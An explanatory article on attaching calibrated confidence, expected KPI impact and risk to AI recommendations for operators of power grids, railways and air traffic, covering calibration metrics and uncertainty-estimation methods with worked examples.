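# Showing Calibrated Confidence, Expected Impact and Risk with AI Recommendations in Critical Infrastructure Control Rooms

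## What does the operator decide, and what should the AI show?

In a control room, a small number of people supervise a large technical network, such as a power grid, a railway or a region of airspace. They compare measurements from the network with the plan and, when the two differ, send instructions, for example to open a breaker, hold a train or reroute a flight. The operator is the trained person who does this work and is accountable for the decision.

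Software has advised some operators for decades. Power engineers were reviewing expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, in 1989, according to *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, a position paper from the European research project AI4REALNET. Many newer assistants learn from simulated operation instead, and they propose whole courses of action. Such a proposal is a recommendation, meaning an action or set of actions that the operator may accept, change or reject. To choose well, the operator needs to know more than what the proposal contains. One way to meet this need is to require that each recommendation come with a statement of how likely it is to work, how it should affect the measures used to judge the operation, and what could go wrong.

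### The work in three control rooms

Grid operators spend much of their time on congestion, which occurs when a line carries more current than it safely can. The current heats the metal and makes it expand, and if the heating goes on long enough, protection equipment automatically disconnects the line. The power then takes other paths and may overload those too. In the worst case, the failures cascade into a large blackout.

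The operator also has to guard against failures that have not happened. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element (N is the state in which every element is available). A line running well below its limit can therefore still be a problem if the loss of a neighbouring line would push it over.

A step that removes or prevents such a violation is a remedial action. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, list the main ones: change how the lines connect at a substation, reschedule generation ("redispatch"), limit consumption, or use batteries. Changing the connections costs little because it only alters the paths open to the power, whereas redispatch means paying power stations to depart from their plans. The engineers find a suitable action largely by hand, with few automated assistants.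 They think of a candidate from experience, run it through a simulator with current and forecast data, and try another if they dislike the result. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. In Grid2Op, the open-source grid simulator of the French grid company RTE, an agent can choose among more than 65,000 discrete actions and some 200 continuous ones.

On the railway the operator is a dispatcher, who usually works in a centre responsible for one region. Swiss Federal Railways alone manages more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and over 40,000 trains run on the German network every day. Timetables this dense leave little slack, so a broken-down train, a defective signal or a crowd slow to board can disrupt them. The dispatcher then changes the speed, order, route or platform of other trains to limit the disruption. Each change affects trains further down the line, so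 one that helps locally can worsen the disruption overall. No known algorithm reliably finds the best new schedule for every large network in the time available. Dispatchers have various software tools, but according to *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* the work remains mainly manual.

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each with controllers who keep the aircraft in it safely apart. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector in two and when to merge quiet ones. Splitting spreads the workload but requires more controllers, who may not be available. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that controllers' ability to monitor traffic is the main limit on capacity. Storms, the activation of military airspace and a controller falling ill all affect the decision.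 The supervisor gathers the relevant information from several platforms, because no integrated tool yet supports the decision.

Each sector has its own key performance indicators (KPIs) for measuring how well the operation is running: line loading and redispatch cost on the grid, delay minutes on the railway, and aircraft separation, flight time and fuel burn in air traffic. Improving one KPI can worsen another. Allowing more aircraft into an airspace sector raises capacity but also the controller's workload, and giving one train priority delays another. The work is also getting harder. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers who must cope with more information, uncertainty, applications and coordination than before.

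Power grid operators already weigh an event's probability against its consequences. Mussi and colleagues explain that operators estimate severity from forecasts or real-time analysis, and probability from statistical studies of past events or a model trained on data. An assistant that states confidence, impact and risk would therefore use terms operators already think in, which is a reason to favour the requirement even before any experiment tests it.

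### The last time to decide

Operators could settle many of their doubts with another simulation or a phone call if they had the time. The last time to decide is the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before its deadline. The calculation is a subtraction:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose protection equipment will disconnect a line at 15:00 unless the flow on it falls. A power station that needs 25 minutes to change its output must receive the order by 14:35, while a switching operation that takes 5 minutes can wait until 14:55. Each option has its own deadline, so an operator who is still studying the problem at 14:40 can no longer use the power station in time, even though they never decided against it.

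This is one reason why operators plan some actions in advance and take others in real time. Preventive actions suit foreseeable problems, high risks, or measures with long lead times. Remedial actions in real time depend on fast measures being available, and some equipment has a cooldown period before anyone may switch it again. (Mussi and colleagues reserve "remedial" for actions in real time, while grid engineers also use the word for measures planned hours ahead.) In air traffic control, supervisors make pre-tactical decisions up to one or two hours ahead and tactical ones within minutes. On the railway, an accident calls for a decision within minutes, while a temporary obstruction may leave a few hours.

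Time pressure is also a large part of the reason for using AI assistance. Conventional optimisation programs can be too slow when an operator has to combine switching with redispatch, because there are so many possible combinations. A trained model can answer quickly enough to leave the operator minutes to check its recommendations. If there are three recommendations and time to simulate only one, stated confidence levels can help the operator choose by showing which one the system is least sure about, provided that they are reliable and arrive before the deadline for the decision.

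### A system that proposes and a person who decides

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways to divide control-room work between people and software. Under AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers and arranges information and may point the operator toward a good decision, but the operator carries out every action. Under joint human-AI decision-making, the operator and the software both observe and can act, or the software gives specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or modifies. Under full AI-based control, the software carries out tasks alone, and the operator directs it and steps in when something breaks.

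The requirement to state confidence, impact and risk applies to recommendations that need a person's approval, an arrangement that can be called operator-supervised AI. Under this arrangement, as Bessa writes in *AINETUS*, a set of slides about the project's software, "Humans remain accountable". An operator who accepts a recommendation therefore answers for an action that the AI worked out. When engineers found an action by hand, the simulations that led to it also showed them how close it came to failing. A recommendation on its own does not include this information. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a person can adequately oversee such a system, even as regulation increasingly demands such oversight.

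Many of the assistants under development use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives a description of the network, such as which lines are in service and how heavily each is loaded, and chooses an action. A simulator then calculates the result and returns a number, the reward, which its designers have set to be high for good outcomes, such as keeping all lines within their limits at low cost. Over many simulated situations, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase its long-run reward. Researchers use the simulators Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Training in a simulator prevents the agent's early mistakes from disrupting real operations.

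This procedure doesn't produce a measure of confidence that a person could use. Many agents calculate a value for each action, but the value estimates future reward, in whatever units the designers chose. Others calculate a probability for each action, which is easier to mistake for confidence, but it is the probability that the agent will pick that action. An agent that picks a switching action 95% of the time has not estimated a 95% chance that the switching will clear the overload, and developers have to add that estimate deliberately.

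### Confidence, expected impact and risk

Confidence is the probability the system gives for a named outcome. The system should name the outcome because "90% confident" by itself might mean that the overload will clear, that no better action exists, or that an experienced operator would agree. Someone can later check a claim such as "a 90% probability that this line stays below its limit for the next two hours."

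The second part, expected KPI impact, is the change the action should make to the operator's own performance measures. It needs a baseline, normally what would happen if the operator did nothing, and a time period over which to measure the change.

Risk combines the probability of a harmful outcome with its severity, so it cannot be calculated by subtracting confidence from 100%. Two actions may each have a 90% chance of success, but failure could cause a few minutes' delay in one case and a blackout in the other. An action can also succeed and still do harm. For example, a switching operation may clear an overload but leave the grid unable to survive the next outage.

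A dispatcher's screen could show confidence, expected impact and risk on one line. For example, the AI might recommend holding a regional train for six minutes so that passengers from a late express can catch it. The confidence might be an 85% chance that they make the connection. The expected impact would be six more minutes of delay for the regional train and fewer stranded passengers. The risk would be a small chance that the waiting train blocks a junction and delays the evening's freight.

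The requirement comes from AI4REALNET ("AI for REAL-world NETwork operation"), a project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under 4 million euros. INESC TEC, a research institute in Portugal, coordinates it, and the partners include the grid companies RTE and TenneT and the German and Swiss railways. The project has six use cases, two each for power grids, railways and air traffic, and the air navigation provider NAV Portugal contributed to them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the project's conceptual framework, which connects the network and its surroundings, the operator, the AI agent and the interface between them. The framework also includes continuous monitoring of the agent and a check against regulatory standards.

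The three-part form combines statements that project members and their partners made in separate places. The clearest wording on confidence is on LF Energy's *AINETUS* page about the project's software, which says operators need to understand what a system recommends, why, and "how confident that recommendation is". Leyli-abadi and colleagues ask for uncertainty quantification, numerical estimates of how far the model and the data could be off, so that people know the system's limits. The grid congestion use case in *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* also mentions confidence levels, but attaches them to an assistant's alerts about coming problems. These levels show how likely a problem is, but not how likely the proposed remedy is to work.

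Support for the second part is less direct. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want enough transparency for the operator to understand the long-term impact of a decision. The project's progress report to September 2025, *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS (the European Commission's database of research results), describes a platform that simulates the future course of a network and computes KPIs from the result, which a statement of impact needs. The report also describes an interface that presents recommendations together with KPIs, but the KPIs it lists there are robustness, transparency, explainability and usability, which are qualities of the AI. A dispatcher can't learn about delay minutes from a usability score, so anyone who writes "show the KPIs" into a specification should say whether they mean KPIs for the AI or for the network.

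Risk has the least support as something to show with each recommendation. Mussi and colleagues describe weighing probability against consequence as part of the operator's work, and Bessa shows an interface with notifications about risks and events next to the AI's suggestions. Neither requires every suggestion to come with its own statement of what could go wrong.

A complete wording would probably be in the project's report on its use cases, *Design of a holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi, Meddeb and colleagues, 2024). According to the official list of project documents, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the report includes requirements for AI-based decision systems, use cases and KPIs. The abstract in Adra's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* covers use cases, KPIs and the framework, but doesn't mention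 confidence or risk.

AINETUS, an open-source package for power grids, implements some of this. It grew out of AI4REALNET and now belongs to LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software. It combines reinforcement learning agents with a fast power-flow calculator, tools that predict when an agent will fail, uncertainty estimation and an operator interface. Bessa gave March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027 as the planned release dates. The trade outlet Enlit World, in *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, has since reported that the package is available to users worldwide, and LF Energy lists it at the "sandbox" stage with a detailed public roadmap still to come. Neither identifies a numbered release, so Bessa's dates are best read as plans. The package's availability also doesn't mean that control rooms use it. GridOptions, a separate tool that already advises operators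 in one control room, still lacked uncertainty quantification when Leyli-abadi and colleagues examined it in 2025.

### Chance in the world and gaps in the model

An AI system's output can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different responses from the operator. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in the model or its data.

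A model might predict the flow, one hour ahead, on a line that carries power away from a wind farm. Because the wind gusts, some predictions will be too high and others too low, even with years of data from that farm. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. If a maintenance crew has also taken a neighbouring line out of service, and the training data contain no case with that line missing, the flow may settle at a quite different level, and the training data do not show where. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training the model on simulations of the grid with that line out can reduce it.

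For the gusts, the sensible response is to keep some margin on the line or have a second action ready. For the missing line, the sensible response is to distrust the model and run the simulation, if there is time before the decision deadline. A single percentage on a screen does not show the operator which situation applies, and a model with no information about the missing line may still give a high percentage. Which uncertainty counts as chance also depends on the instruments. Wind sensors upstream of the farm, for example, would make some of what looked like pure chance predictable.

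### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A grid operator learns that a line will overload in one hour. If the overload persists, it will cost 1,000,000 euros. The AI system presents three options and gives each one's probability of failure, meaning that the overload persists.

| Option | What the operator does | Cost of the action | Stated probability of failure |
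|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switches a substation | None | 3% |
| B | Reschedules generation | 40,000 euros | 1% |
| C | Waits | None | 40% |

Option B costs 40,000 euros whether or not the rescheduling works. Option C is a real option because forecasts are sometimes wrong, and an overload may not occur or may clear without intervention.

The case is simpler than any real control-room decision. It has one KPI, money, and one kind of harm, and it ignores the state in which each option would leave the rest of the grid. The costs are given as facts, but the percentages come from the system. An operator who uses them to choose between A and B is assuming that actions with a stated failure probability of 3% fail about three times in a hundred.

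## What does it mean for a recommendation to be calibrated?

An operator who takes the percentages in the running example at face value assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, someone must first define success and then count how often it occurs.

### Naming the event

A bare "90% confident" can be right under one reading and wrong under another. Suppose a system recommends a switching action to clear an overload and forecasts that the line's loading will fall to between 80% and 95% of its limit. The operator carries out the action and the loading falls to 70%, but another action would also have cleared the overload and left the rest of the grid in a better state. The "90%" counts as a success if it meant that the overload would clear, and as a failure if it meant that the loading would fall within the forecast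 range or that the action was the best one.

It is especially hard to check whether a recommended action was the best available, because the operator carries out only one action and nobody observes what the alternatives would have done. Engineers can simulate the alternatives, but the check then depends on the simulator's accuracy. And when every option is poor, even the best one may be likely to fail.

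In machine learning, the word also has a narrower meaning. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes "confidence calibration", which compares the probability a classifier gives its top choice with how often that choice is correct. For a model that learned by imitating operators, "correct" means that the operator chose the same action. The model's recommendations could match the operator's choice 90% of the time but clear the overload only half the time.

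Even a claim that names a line, a limit and a time window needs a condition, such as "if the operator switches this substation by 14:55". If the operator rejects the recommendation, the claim cannot be tested, so the records contain outcomes only for accepted recommendations. Operators presumably accept the ones that look sound, so the success rate in the records may be higher than it would be for everything the system proposed.

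### The definition and the reliability diagram

Let Y be 1 if the named event occurs and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability the system states. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p

The vertical bar means "among the cases where". *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives a weather example. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Models that fall short are usually overconfident, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). For example, a model predicts rain with 90% probability, but it rains on only 70% of those days.

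Calibration is a property of a whole series of forecasts and doesn't guarantee that any single one is accurate. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Likewise, two AI assistants could give the same switching action different probabilities and both be calibrated.

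Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident system's points fall below the diagonal at high stated probabilities of success. The diagram is easy to draw if the system states only a few round values, but most models produce values such as 0.8713 that rarely repeat, so analysts sort them into bins and plot one point per bin.

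The choice of bins can change how well calibrated a set of forecasts looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The same forecasts produced drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The paper proposes an algorithm that chooses the bins on the assumption that the observed frequency should never fall as the stated probability rises. The paper also draws bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance. For the European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey, the algorithm put values from about 17% to 38% in one bin, and it rained on 12.5% of those days.

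### Expected calibration error

An invented record of 300 recommendations, with "the action clears the overload" as the event, is enough to work through the usual measures:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Successes | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

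ECE = (200/300) × 0.1 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.067

The stated confidence is off by 6.7 percentage points on average. The formula ignores whether the confidence is too high or too low, so a system that stated 0.7 where this one states 0.9 would have the same ECE but be too cautious.

ECE is popular because it is easy to explain, but a tiny change in the forecasts can change it a lot. Gopalan and Hu give an example that also applies to the grid. Suppose an action always works in one situation and always fails in another, and the two situations are equally common. A system that states 50% in both has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 50.1% where the action works and 49.9% where it fails, its forecasts are slightly better, but its ECE jumps to almost 0.5 because each situation now forms its own group with a gap of 0.499. Sorting the values into bins does not reliably fix this, because the result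 can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* also warns that ECE estimated from a finite sample is biased.

One remedy is smooth calibration error, which weights the gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes by a function that can change only gradually with the stated probability, so a tiny shift in the forecasts has only a tiny effect on the error. Anyone who writes a limit on expected calibration error (ECE) into a specification should at least set the bins in advance.

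### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the example, each of the 160 successes at 0.9 contributes 0.1², and each of the 40 failures contributes 0.9². Each of the 60 successes at 0.6 contributes 0.4², and each of the 40 failures contributes 0.6². The total is 1.6 + 32.4 + 9.6 + 14.4 = 58, and dividing by 300 gives 0.193.

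That number mixes several things. In a group with stated probability p and observed frequency q, the average squared error equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is miscalibration, and the second is the scatter that remains even if the system states q exactly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries the algebra through to a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Murphy:

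Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed frequency, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. In the example it is (2/3) × 0.1² = 0.007. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, which is 220/300, or 0.733. Here it is (2/3) × (0.8 − 0.733)² + (1/3) × (0.6 − 0.733)² = 0.009. Uncertainty depends only on how often actions succeed, so no forecaster can change it. Here it is 0.733 × 0.267 = 0.196. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.193 (0.194 if the rounded values are used).

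The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an action has an 80% chance of success, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.16, and stating 0.9 gives 0.17. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of the squared difference, stating 0.8 would give 0.32 and stating 1.0 would give only 0.20. Developers who trained or selected a model by that score would therefore reward overconfidence.

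Other proper scoring rules penalize errors differently. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a system that states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Counting wrong yes-or-no predictions is also proper, but only weakly, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, because the count depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls. A system could state 51% or 99% for the same action and get the same score, so the count is a poor test of stated confidence.

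### Calibrated and useless

A system that stated 73.3% for every recommendation in the example would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 73.3% of the actions succeed. Its ECE would be zero, compared with 0.067 for the original system. But it would not help an operator choose between two actions, because both would carry the same number. Simeone, like Gopalan and Hu, uses a forecaster that always states the base rate to show that calibration alone does not make a forecast informative.

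The constant system has a Brier score of 0.196, slightly worse than the overconfident system's 0.193. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a simple test, which is that a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability error. The overconfident system passes, with a resolution of 0.009 and a reliability error of 0.007.

A small difference in score can still matter to an operator. Suppose an action is worth taking only if its chance of success exceeds 70%, with each success gaining 0.3 units and each failure losing 0.7. An operator using the constant system accepts all 300 recommendations and gains 10 units. An operator using the overconfident system accepts the 200 recommendations rated 0.9, rejects the 100 rated 0.6, and gains 20 units. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) examines whether deploying a perfectly calibrated predictor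 is always better than deploying a miscalibrated one, and in this example the miscalibrated one is better.

Real forecasts can also score worse than the base rate. At Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, whereas stating the season's overall frequency of rain every day would have scored 0.244. The forecasts' ability to distinguish wetter days from drier ones lowered their score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066. There were only 86 forecasts, so the exact figures are imprecise.

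Correcting the probabilities can remove this kind of error without making the model any better at telling cases apart. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rain from Australian weather records and then adjusted its probabilities. The adjustment reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy went from 79.5% to 79.7%.

Forecasters want their predictions to be sharp as well as calibrated. A sharp prediction gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, or a narrow range. The usual principle is to make predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, which *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) takes from earlier work by Gneiting and colleagues. Sharpness alone is not enough, because a system that states 99% for everything is very sharp even if it is often wrong.

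### Ranges for numerical KPIs

Delay minutes and line loading are quantities, so the probability of a single yes-or-no event leaves out much of what the operator wants to know. The system can instead state a range, such as "between 20 and 50 minutes of delay this evening, with 90% probability". If the system's 90% ranges are calibrated, about 90% of them should contain the true value. This share is called coverage.

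A system can always reach its target coverage by making its ranges wide enough. In a test in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), a standard method for building these ranges returned an infinite one at the 99.99% level. That range was certain to contain the true value but gave no information about it. Reports of coverage should therefore include the average width of the ranges.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines both concerns. It applies to a full forecast distribution, written F(x), the stated probability that the KPI will be at most x. If the true value turns out to be y, then

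CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the KPI is at most x", added up over every possible x. The result is in the KPI's own units, and lower is better. Suppose a train's delay will be either 4 or 10 minutes, with equal chances. A system that states exactly this gets a CRPS of 1.5 minutes whichever happens. A system that states 7 minutes as a certainty gets 3 minutes either way, since for a single value the CRPS is just the absolute error. The score favours the system that admits it does not know which delay will occur.

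### Calibration in storms and at peak load

All of these measures are averages, and a control room's worst hours make up only a small part of them. For example, a system might make 1,000 recommendations at 90% confidence, 950 in calm weather and 50 in storms. If 874 of the calm-weather actions and 26 of the storm actions succeed, the total is exactly 900 and the system looks perfectly calibrated, even though only 52% of its recommended actions succeed in storms.

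Agrawal and O'Sullivan found a gap of this kind in forecasts of day-ahead electricity prices in Great Britain. A standard benchmark model's 90% intervals covered 89.3% of hours over a full test year, closer to the target than any other model they assessed. But the intervals covered just 6% of the hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour. Such hours are rare (52 in 2025, about 0.6% of the year), so a model's intervals could miss all of them and lose only about half a percentage point of overall coverage.

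The 6% figure needs careful interpretation because it covers only hours that turned out to be extreme, and even an ideal forecaster would cover fewer than 90% of cases selected this way. Judging forecasts only on such cases also rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Still, a combination of three models covered 65% of the same hours, which suggests that much of the shortfall was avoidable.

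For a control room, it is safer to test calibration separately for groups of cases defined by what was known when the system made the recommendation, such as the hour of the day, a storm warning in force, a high load forecast or a line out for maintenance. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025), the baseline methods' intervals missed their target coverage substantially in the early morning and evening and were overconfident at peak hours. Sometimes the design of the interval causes this unevenness. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) contrasts intervals whose ends vary with the conditions, which can in principle reach 90% coverage in every situation, with fixed-width intervals, which aim for 90% only on average.

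Calibration within groups makes this a requirement. For every group g on a list,

P(Y = 1 | stated p, case in g) = p

The system in the storm example would fail because 52% is far from 90%. Theorists call the general version multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as calibration on every group in a large family, provided each group is big enough and the available data show who belongs to it.

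Both provisos are a problem for control rooms. Fifty storm cases spread over ten confidence levels average five per level, and splitting them again by season or by which line is out soon leaves groups with one case or none. The requirement also covers only the listed groups. If nobody thought to include "storm while a neighbouring line is out", the system can pass every test and still be badly wrong in that situation.

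### Calibration for decisions

A calibration error matters to an operator when it changes what they should do. In the running example, option B reschedules generation for 40,000 euros and fails 1% of the time. If a failure costs a million euros, B costs 50,000 euros on average. Option A, the free switching action, is cheaper on average if it fails less than 5% of the time. Its stated failure probability is 3%, but if actions with that stated probability really fail 6% of the time, the operator will choose A when B is cheaper on average. This gap of three percentage points would be hard to see on a reliability diagram. The stated 40% for option C, waiting, could be wrong by 20 points and waiting would still be the worst choice.

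Perfect calibration protects against such mistakes in one sense. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who relies only on a calibrated forecast can do no better, on average, than to act as if each stated probability were true, whatever their costs are. This helps when one assistant serves several control rooms with different costs.

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so researchers also measure how much the remaining error can harm decisions. Calibration decision loss is the largest average loss anyone could suffer by trusting the stated probabilities instead of correcting for their errors, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, or between 0.004 and 0.13 for the worked example. If the best and worst outcomes are a million euros apart, this largest average loss is between about 4,400 and 133,000 euros per decision,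 so the ECE alone is a poor guide to what miscalibration could cost.

Zhao and colleagues propose a more targeted approach called decision calibration. They start from a set of loss functions, each describing how much a particular decision maker would lose under each possible outcome. For every loss function in the set, the average loss calculated from the stated probabilities must equal the actual average loss. An operator whose loss function is in the set then knows in advance what average loss a policy will produce, and cannot do better by following a rule designed for another loss function in the set. Calibrating only the top choice gives this assurance to essentially only those who either accept that choice or say "I don't know" at a fixed loss. Calibrating the whole distribution gives it to everyone, but can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible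 outcomes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of actions, which suits an operator choosing among three options better than an agent choosing among 65,000.

Decision calibration improved decisions compared with existing corrections in tests on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. These tasks are quite different from running a power grid. The method may also require a lot of computation, since *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient. The consequences of control-room decisions can also be hard to quantify, particularly when one option risks a blackout and another delays thousands of passengers.

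Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee covers average losses, not individual decisions. It also assumes that the decision maker uses only the stated probabilities, whereas operators also see radar, alarms and maintenance plans, and talk to colleagues in the field. In the storm example, an operator who trusts the 90% does as well as possible with that number alone, but one who also sees the storm knows to treat it as roughly 50%.

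## How can the system estimate how sure it is?

A system must output a probability before anyone can check its calibration, and many prediction models do not produce one by default. A neural network that forecasts line loading may return only "92% of the limit", which leaves the operator to guess whether 99% is also plausible. A single number does not show how much real outcomes vary. For example, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard physics model of aircraft performance, gives a time of 499 seconds for a typical Boeing 737-800 climb. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) compares this with 50 real climbs, whose times to reach 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds.

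Several methods give a range or a full distribution instead of a single number, and others correct the probabilities a model already outputs. They differ in the kind of uncertainty they capture and in how much computing they need while the operator waits, and few of them provide any guarantees.

### Bayesian models and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian model begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible relationships between the inputs and the outcome. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the relationships that fit them. The forecast averages over the relationships that remain plausible, so it covers a wider range of outcomes where they disagree. This spread is epistemic uncertainty, and developers usually add a noise term for randomness in the outcome itself.

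A Gaussian process applies this idea to curves and surfaces. The developer chooses a covariance function k, which sets how closely the outcomes of two cases should resemble each other given how similar their inputs are. Let X be the training inputs, Y their outcomes, m the average expected before any data, and K the table of covariances between all pairs of training cases. The forecast for a new case x is a normal distribution with

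mean = m + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (Y − m)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

The calculation is easy to do by hand with one training case and no measurement noise. Suppose climb times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the one recorded climb was 40 seconds slower than average. If the new flight is similar enough that its climb time has a correlation of 0.9 with the recorded one, the forecast is 36 seconds slower than average, with a standard deviation of 26 seconds (60 × √(1 − 0.9²)). If the correlation is only 0.1, the forecast is 4 seconds slower than average, and the standard deviation stays at about 60 seconds.

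The forecast therefore widens automatically when a case resembles nothing in the training data, provided the inputs show the difference. A Gaussian process whose inputs omit which lines are in service cannot react to an unfamiliar outage. The variance formula also omits the observed outcomes, Y, so surprising outcomes do not widen the forecast once the developer has fitted the covariance function. The stated probabilities are right only if the covariance function and the normal distribution suit the problem.

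The slowest step is inverting K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases. Hodgkin and colleagues had 36,594 climb segments for the 737-800 alone, so they used an approximation that summarises the data with up to 1,000 representative points.

Some newer models learn in advance to approximate Bayesian forecasts for any table of data. In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) tested one of them, TabPFN, on the output of two British wind farms. TabPFN's day-ahead 90% ranges were already reliable whether the weather forecast was for light, moderate or strong wind.

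### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network k returns a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ². The combined mean μ is the average of the μₖ, and the combined variance is

σ² = average of σₖ² + average of (μₖ − μ)²

The average of the networks' variances estimates chance in the world, and the spread of their means estimates uncertainty from gaps in the model. Suppose three networks forecast a line's loading at 85%, 90% and 95% of its limit, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average variance is 16 and the variance of the means is 16.7, which gives a combined standard deviation of 5.7 points. Keeping the two parts separate is useful because three networks that all forecast 90% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points would give the same total.

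Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong where that data has gaps, so the spread of an ensemble's predictions needs to be checked against outcomes. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses 15,000 further observations to convert the spread of five networks' predictions into intervals, rather than treating it as a calibrated standard deviation.

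At run time the system must evaluate every network for each forecast. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of airborne obstacles, describes the extra computation and memory as a burden for onboard computers. Control rooms have larger machines, but an assistant that screens thousands of candidate actions must do the extra computation for each one.

Hodgkin and colleagues compared ensembles of eight networks with Gaussian processes on climbing aircraft in UK airspace. They used 60 days of radar data from between May 2019 and April 2020, covering ten aircraft types, along with weather forecasts and details such as the airline and origin airport. The models predicted thrust and airspeed, and BADA's equations turned these predictions into 500 possible climbs for each flight, so the results were consistent with the physics of flight.

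For climb time, the researchers measured how much each method reduced the CRPS (the error score for full distributions) compared with a baseline model that ignored weather and airline. On the 737-800, the ensemble reduced it by 35% and the Gaussian process by 31%. On the less common Dash 8 turboprop, the Gaussian process reduced it by 40% and the ensemble by 29%. The ensemble did better on all three aircraft types with more than 20,000 climb segments, and the Gaussian process did better on six of the other seven. Neither method is reliable with very little data. Both scored worse than the baseline on the airspeed of the Pilatus PC-12, which had 461 segments.

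CRPS rewards sharpness as well as calibration, so these results do not show whether 90% of flights fell inside the models' 90% ranges.

### Quantile regression and predicted distributions

A cheaper approach is to have one network predict both a central value and its own spread. Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, did this for arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea, using a year of flight tracks from 2023. For each aircraft within 70 nautical miles, their network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the time left until landing. If the true time is y, the training loss for each aircraft is

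½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Predicting a larger σ reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the logarithmic term in the loss. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the network's errors.

The mean error was 38 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for the best of the simpler models. In one example with low cloud and an aircraft leaving its usual route, the network's uncertainty estimate was much higher than in an orderly flow under clear skies. This is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues did not test how often the true landing times fell inside the predicted ranges. They also acknowledge that a normal distribution cannot represent a landing time with two likely values, which might occur when it is unclear whether the controller will grant a shortcut.

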